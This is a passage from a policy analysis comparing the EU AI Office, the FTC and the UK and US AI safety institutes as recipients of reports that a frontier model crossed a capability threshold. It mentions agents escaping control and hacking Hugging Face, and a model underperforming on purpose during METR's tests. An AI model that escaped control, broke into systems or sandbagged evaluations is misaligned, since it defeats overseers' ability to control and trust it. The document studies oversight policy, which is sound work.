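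The announced duties do not include telling the government that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Recommendation 3 allows for such a duty, because it does not limit reporting to the examples it gives. If Australia's law requires reporting only of incidents, the new regulator might still learn about dangerous capabilities from independent evaluations, depending on when those take place and who receives the results.

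### From incidents to crossings

These cases are indirect evidence about threshold crossings, because an incident usually has a victim or a witness. Hugging Face detected its own breach and announced it before OpenAI came forward. Services Australia could examine its server once it knew where to look. But if a company finds that a model can help novices make a pathogen and tells nobody, outsiders may have no way to notice. Reported incidents therefore cannot be used to estimate how many crossings go unreported.

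Companies may also disclose dangerous capabilities more readily than incidents. An incident is embarrassing and can lead to lawsuits, while a dangerous capability is also evidence of an impressive product. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about the break-in, but it announced its suspicion about Astra's cyber abilities the day after forming it. This comparison makes voluntary disclosure look somewhat better than it is, because OpenAI was about to delay a major release and needed to explain why. It would not have had that reason to disclose the abilities of a model it never planned to sell.

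OpenAI did not intend to release the main model behind the Hugging Face break-in, so no Model Report on it would have been due in the EU. California might have received a quarterly summary, if the model was large enough and OpenAI had assessed the risk of using it internally. Otherwise, officials might first have learned what the model could do from a report about something it had already done. The present duties would therefore have allowed OpenAI to find that the model had crossed a capability threshold and not tell officials, though this does not show that it did so.

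Some lessons from incidents apply more directly to threshold crossings. Lawyers were still arguing in October about whether a break-in with a known victim was reportable. A rule that depended on whether a model had "substantial" dangerous capabilities would be even more open to dispute, unless the law named the tests and the results that trigger a report. The unread email in Canberra is relevant to any notification scheme, because a warning about a pathogen would be delayed just as long if it went to the wrong inbox.

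California already has a proposal to close much of this gap, and its governor has ordered officials to recommend changes to the state's AI law. GovAI wants reporting rules to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would include events like the Hugging Face break-in whether or not they caused harm. The Institute for Law & AI's amendments would require large developers to report every quarter on risks from all their models, including unreleased ones, and to disclose any finding that a model has reached, or is "likely to reach", a capability that could lead to a catastrophe.

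The words "likely to reach" would make some reports due earlier, because a developer could not wait for a trial to finish if early results already pointed clearly one way. The institute would also require an update within 24 hours when a risk substantially exceeds the level last reported. Unlike the quarterly disclosure, which depends on capability, this deadline depends on risk. In the pathogen case, a developer that trusted its safeguards could decide on day 24 that the risk had barely changed and leave the finding for its next quarterly report, which might be due two months after the model's release.

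## Whether the EU AI Office, the FTC and the safety institutes are independent and able to act

Schuett and colleagues gave their respondents three examples of an independent public body: the EU AI Office, the FTC and AI safety institutes. None is fully independent of politicians. The AI Office can demand access to a model and restrict its sale, but it is short of specialists. The UK's institute has specialists but no legal power over developers. The FTC can make companies answer questions, but its job is to protect consumers and competition, and a dangerous capability may not harm either.

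The table compares the bodies by whether ministers can control them, whether they depend on developers, whether they can compel information, whether they have the staff and security to handle test results, and whether they can act on those results. The two best-known institutes have separate columns.

| Test | EU AI Office | FTC | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate from ministers | Partly: free of national governments, but under a commissioner | Weakly: the president has dismissed commissioners | No: inside a ministry | No: inside the Commerce Department |
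| Separate from developers | Mostly, though it also promotes AI | Mostly | Partly: needs their consent for access | Partly: needs their consent for access |
| Can compel information | Yes, but disputed for models still in testing | Yes | No | No |
| Technical staff and secure handling | Some experts, too few; security little tested | Technologists, but no programme for testing dangerous capabilities | Strong | Skilled testers |
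| Can act on a report | Yes: can order safeguards, withdraw a model and impose fines | Only against unfair or deceptive practices | No: can only advise | No: can only advise, though its parent department has powers |

### The AI Office's place in the Commission

The AI Office is not a separate legal entity. The AI Act defines it as a "function" of the European Commission, and references to the office mean the Commission, according to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. The office is part of the Commission's department for communications networks, content and technology. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, speaks publicly about its enforcement work.

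The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which gives it some distance from national ministers. The EU treaties forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government, so a French minister could not lawfully order the office to ignore a report about a French developer. But commissioners are politicians with their own policies, and the Commission decides whether to fine a company. The office therefore passes the looser test of independence, but it fails the stricter one if a commissioner counts as a minister.

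The EU AI Office also has a conflict of interest like the one in the US Commerce Department. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, it both enforces the rules and encourages businesses to adopt AI. Four of its six units deal with research, innovation or beneficial uses. The other two, for compliance and safety, would handle a report about a dangerous capability.

The Commission can also come under pressure from outside Europe. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in 2026, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes campaigners who urged the Commission to use its AI powers anyway. Since most frontier developers are American, restricting one of their models could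 start a trade dispute, and the Commission would have to weigh that risk in a way that a purely technical body would not.

### Too few people for the job

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked in compliance and 38 in AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission had proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 EU budget. Other estimates of what the office needs are much higher. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the two units alone should have at least 200 people. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

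Reading notifications would not take that many people. O'Brien and colleagues thought that 15 people could sort up to 1,000 reports a year. Checking a report is much more work, because someone has to rerun the tests, look for abilities the developer missed and judge the safeguards. The same 72 people also have to supervise compliance with the other rules for general-purpose models, including those on copyright.

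Low pay is one obstacle to hiring at the EU AI Office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office's job advertisements in 2025 offered salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn seven figures. Candidates had to be EU citizens and often waited months for a decision, by which time some had taken other jobs. The office attracted good researchers, including one from Google and one from the UK's AISI, but at least two of its staff moved to AISI that year.

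The EU AI Office has since filled some gaps. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser, a post it had been trying to fill since 2024.

Secure handling is harder to judge from outside. In May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. When journalists asked what would stop that access from falling into the wrong hands, a spokesman promised only to take the necessary precautions, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The spokesman had not yet settled which part of the EU's institutions would use the model. Brundage's worry about sending company secrets to Brussels therefore still had some basis a year after he raised it.

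### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office relied on developers to cooperate voluntarily. That spring, the Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without obtaining access, while OpenAI offered access to its own model. The office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk. In the worst case, it can have the model withdrawn from the EU market.

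The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For ignoring a request for information, Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1%, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the full 3%, which matches Article 101 of the Act. Some models are not yet fully subject to enforcement, because developers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

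*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials who are evaluating a model ask for access to its weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did.

This is much more access than outside evaluators usually get. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, cites METR's early tests of OpenAI's o3 model, in which METR warned that its set-up could not reliably handle a model that underperformed on purpose. Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, also wanted the law to guarantee access to versions of a model without safeguards. The adopted article does not mention these versions, but access equal to that of employees would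 probably include them. Such access matters a great deal in the invented pathogen case, because refusals would hide the model's capabilities.

The Commission can also keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act (a prima facie breach). This emergency power would not apply to a developer that honestly reports crossing a capability threshold and has good safeguards, because that developer has not broken the Act. If officials thought the safeguards were poor, they could argue that the developer had failed in its duty to reduce systemic risk. Otherwise they would have to carry out an evaluation first.

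### The scientific panel

The most independent part of the EU's system is a panel of 60 outside experts, which the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026. Its members serve renewable two-year terms. They cannot work for a developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission must publish their declarations of interest. The panel includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Brundage.

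The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It can start preparing one without the office's permission. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the Commission "may" then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk, even if the compute rule missed it.

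An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the members, or 31 people on a full panel. This protects developers from an alert raised by one alarmed expert, but it works better for public controversies than for secret information. Before the panel could warn the AI Office about a pathogen finding, dozens of members would have to learn enough about it to vote.

The panel also has trouble getting such findings. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), one of the panel's appointed rapporteurs can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if a third of the members support the request. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and can refuse it on security grounds. The office also helps run the panel's secretariat, and its scientific adviser, Abate, is listed as a panel member. These arrangements don't mean that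 the experts lack independence of mind, but if the office overlooked a notification, the panel might never know that it existed. A duty to send a copy of each notification to the panel's chair and two or three members with security training would fix much of this.

The panel has had little time to prove itself. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year before its own powers began in August 2026. The Commission appointed the members two months before those powers began. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them and AI systems that improve themselves.

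### The first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The summer's hacks were an early test for the AI Office. Officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). The Commission sent its first binding requests for information in late August. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

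OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. On 6 November it sent more questions, this time about the number of incidents and which had happened in Europe.

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon why these questions were needed. She said that the companies had reported incidents as required, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported. Her account suggests that regulators with strong investigative powers still need notification, because officials can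 demand answers about an incident only once they know enough to ask.

*L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, from the French technology site KultureGeek, reported that the replies to the Commission's requests arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings can end in a fine, but opening them would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

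About five months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face, which is not slow for a legal case of this kind. Christoph treats the Commission's enforcement of its rules for large online platforms as a precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of those rules taking effect, but none of its early cases produced a fine in the first year. A biodefence agency that needed to know about a pathogen finding could not wait for such a procedure, so the AI Office would have to pass on the warning separately from any investigation of the developer, perhaps on the day the warning arrived.

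### Models still in testing

The requests have reopened the argument over whether the AI Act's research exemption covers models that a company is only testing. Punto Informatico reported that a Commission official offered a compromise in which the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. It would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official thought had happened with Hugging Face.

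Bloomberg's sources described another route, which is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. That would let the Commission examine what a company did before anything escaped. Supporters of the exemption would reply that this leaves very little of the exemption, and a court may eventually have to decide.

The official's version would help the office investigate escapes but not threshold crossings. If the model in the pathogen case stays on the developer's own computers, it has not left the test environment, and officials would have no clear right to ask about it. The office would gain its strongest claim to information about a dangerous unreleased model only after the developer had lost control of it. A law that required notification of crossings in unreleased models would therefore also have to give the office power over those models. Otherwise, the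 office could receive a report and have no legal means of following it up.

The EU AI Office has set up a secure channel through which people who work with developers can report possible violations in confidence, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The channel is only a partial solution, because a developer that has no duty to report exceeding a capability threshold commits no violation by staying silent about it.

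### The FTC and the president

On paper, the FTC was once the most independent of these bodies. Congress gave it five commissioners with seven-year terms, allowed no more than three from the same party, and let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

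In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of those things. Slaughter sued, and lower courts ordered her reinstatement. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could keep her out of office while it considered the case. It also agreed to decide whether to overrule the 1935 precedent, and heard arguments that December.

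Regardless of the Court's final judgment, the episode made the FTC less independent of the president as a recipient of reports. A commissioner who insisted on acting against a favoured company could lose the job at once and then spend a year or more in court trying to get it back. The dismissals also left only Republicans on the commission, so no member of the opposing party could have read a confidential report and objected if the majority ignored it. Under Moran's bill, leaders of both parties in Congress would be informed, which would provide that kind of check.

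The White House has other ways to influence the commission. A February 2025 executive order requires independent agencies to follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretation of the law. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for a review of FTC orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December the commission set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, and cited the plan as a reason. It is reasonable to doubt that this commission would resist the White House over a frontier model, even if the Rytr order was a bad one.

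### What the FTC could do with a report

The FTC has much stronger powers to get information. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer detailed questions about their business, even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about chatbots that act as companions. It can also demand documents and testimony in an investigation.

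An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the commission was investigating AI laboratories, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation shows that the FTC can question frontier developers without a new law, but it does not create a continuing duty for developers to report, unprompted, later test results that worry them.

The FTC's mandate limits what it could do with such a result. It enforces the law against unfair or deceptive practices, which, as CNA explained, could cover a company that hides known dangers or makes false claims about its safeguards. In the pathogen example, the FTC would have a good case if the developer advertised that the model gives novices no meaningful help, although its safety committee concluded the opposite on day 24. If the developer described the danger honestly and released the model anyway, there would be no deception to punish.

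The FTC might still be able to bring a charge of unfairness, but it would have to show that the developer's practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. Most of the people a pathogen would endanger are not the developer's customers, and the injury would depend on someone later committing a crime. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. A company that breaks a later FTC order can face heavy penalties, but these would be more useful for enforcing promises about safeguards than for responding to an urgent warning.

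The FTC employs technologists and has long experience with trade secrets, which the FTC Act forbids it to publish. It has no programme for testing whether models can help make pathogens, and would have to ask another agency to interpret the results of such tests. It is therefore a poor first choice to receive a report about biological weapons, and is better placed to police what companies tell the public afterwards.

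### The safety institutes: access by agreement

The UK's AISI has the strongest technical team of the bodies considered here. It started in 2023 with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million, and by August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them in technical roles, according to Transformer. It could pay more than the civil service normally does and hire people of nearly any nationality.

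Although AISI is free from bureaucracy, it is not independent of ministers. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no law guarantees its existence or protects its leaders from dismissal. Jade Leung, one of its best-known recruits, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Close contact with the centre of government can get an urgent warning to the right person within hours, but it also means that the government of the day can decide what the institute works on and publishes.

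AISI's relationship with developers is close too, partly because it hires from them. Leung had worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind. More importantly, the institute cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's agreement. Its record suggests that companies often agree. In May 2026 it was the only European public body that had tested Mythos directly, while the Commission had managed to get only meetings.

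The developer controls the timetable for AISI's tests. AISI ran out of time to complete some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released the model anyway, which it was entitled to do. An institute with the legal power to delay a release could have insisted on finishing. AISI can advise ministers or publish its concerns, but a developer that disliked the publicity could offer less access next time.

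CAISI, the American institute, has much the same legal weakness. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards and does not regulate companies. In August 2024, its predecessor signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. Neither company had to tell the institute if a model crossed a threshold.

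Such cooperation can still produce results quickly. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. A company is likely to welcome such a report because it can fix its product and avoid embarrassment, but it might be less welcoming if CAISI concluded that it should postpone a release.

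CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, does have power over developers, and in June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic's models. A developer would have little reason to see CAISI as neutral if its findings might reach the officials who issue those orders. Most other countries' institutes also work by agreement with developers. The EU is the main exception, since its AI Office belongs to the international network of institutes and can also fine the companies it tests.

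### Skill in one place, power in another

Suppose the developer in the pathogen case sends its notice on day 24, six days before the planned release. AISI would have staff who could understand it immediately and might begin testing the next day if the developer agreed, but they could do nothing if it refused. The FTC could demand the underlying data, but it would need outside help to interpret the answer and would struggle to find legal grounds to intervene. The AI Office would come closest to being able to both understand the notice and act on it. However, it would have to find a few available biosecurity specialists among the 38 people in its safety unit, and the developer might argue that the Act did not yet apply.

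Some of this is an accident of history. The UK created an institute before it had a law for it to enforce, and the EU wrote its law before it had enough staff. But testing and enforcement are also in tension, because engineers may talk more freely to a team that cannot fine their employer. This is one of the better arguments for leaving AISI without powers, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic will have made it more persuasive to companies.

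However, a developer can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement just when the results become alarming. Companies have good reasons to cooperate while the institute mainly helps them find bugs. No one has yet seen how a frontier developer responds when an institute wants to delay the developer's most important product of the year.

It can also be hard to find evaluators who are both skilled and independent of developers, because most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or taken money from them. Under the EU's rules, the Commission should consider whether an outside evaluator had a contract with any developer in the past 12 months. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who have worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years, as Uuk notes, and the European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare their interests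 from the past five years.

Uuk found the Commission's draft too weak, but his proposal differed from the medicines agency's rule. He wanted no restrictions on evaluators' past industry ties until August 2028, because there are so few candidates, and tighter limits after that. He also proposed banning evaluators from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after their appointment. The final regulation added a compulsory declaration of interests, which the draft had lacked. It requires experts to stay independent during their appointment, but its article on independence contains no such ban on later employment, so an evaluator hoping to join a developer would have a reason to judge it leniently.

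### Proposed remedies

Australia plans to give the legal powers over frontier AI companies to a proposed regulator, with the AI Safety Institute providing technical help. The institute could then keep the kind of informal relationship with developers that makes early testing possible. Under a notification scheme, the regulator could receive the report and ask the institute to check it.

The arrangement would work only if the two organisations had to share information. The regulator might act too late if the institute could keep a worrying result confidential to protect its access, but developers might show the institute less if it had to pass on everything. A reasonable rule would let the institute keep ordinary bugs and unfinished tests to itself but require it to tell the regulator about evidence that a model had crossed a threshold, and developers would know this rule before they handed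 over the model.

Australia's regulator would be independent of ministers only if the law made it so. Important details include who appoints and dismisses its head, whether ministers can give it directions about a particular company, and where its budget comes from. The FTC's recent history is a warning that even clear statutory protections may not hold against a determined president, although Australia's constitution and courts are different.

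The United States could instead strengthen CAISI by giving it the lead role and the enforcement office that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed. This would be quicker than creating a new agency and would combine skilled testers and legal powers in one body, but the testers and the powers would remain under the Commerce Secretary. El-Sayed's plan for an independent safety agency would be further from the administration's control, if the Supreme Court allows Congress to protect the agency's leaders from dismissal.

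A new regulator would need years to become useful. The AI Office opened in 2024 and still had no head for its safety unit in autumn 2025. A new regulator would have to start by borrowing specialists from an existing institute, much as Australia's is supposed to, until it could hire its own.

The simplest improvement for the EU would be to fund more staff. The 38 proposed posts would expand the two enforcement units by about half, to 110, if the Parliament and member states approve the money and the office can fill the posts. Moving those units into a separate agency would give them more independence. The European Medicines Agency offers a partial model, because its scientists assess a medicine and the Commission then makes the legal decision. A similar AI agency could receive notifications and publish its advice, with sensitive details removed, so that a commissioner who rejected the advice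 would have to do so publicly.
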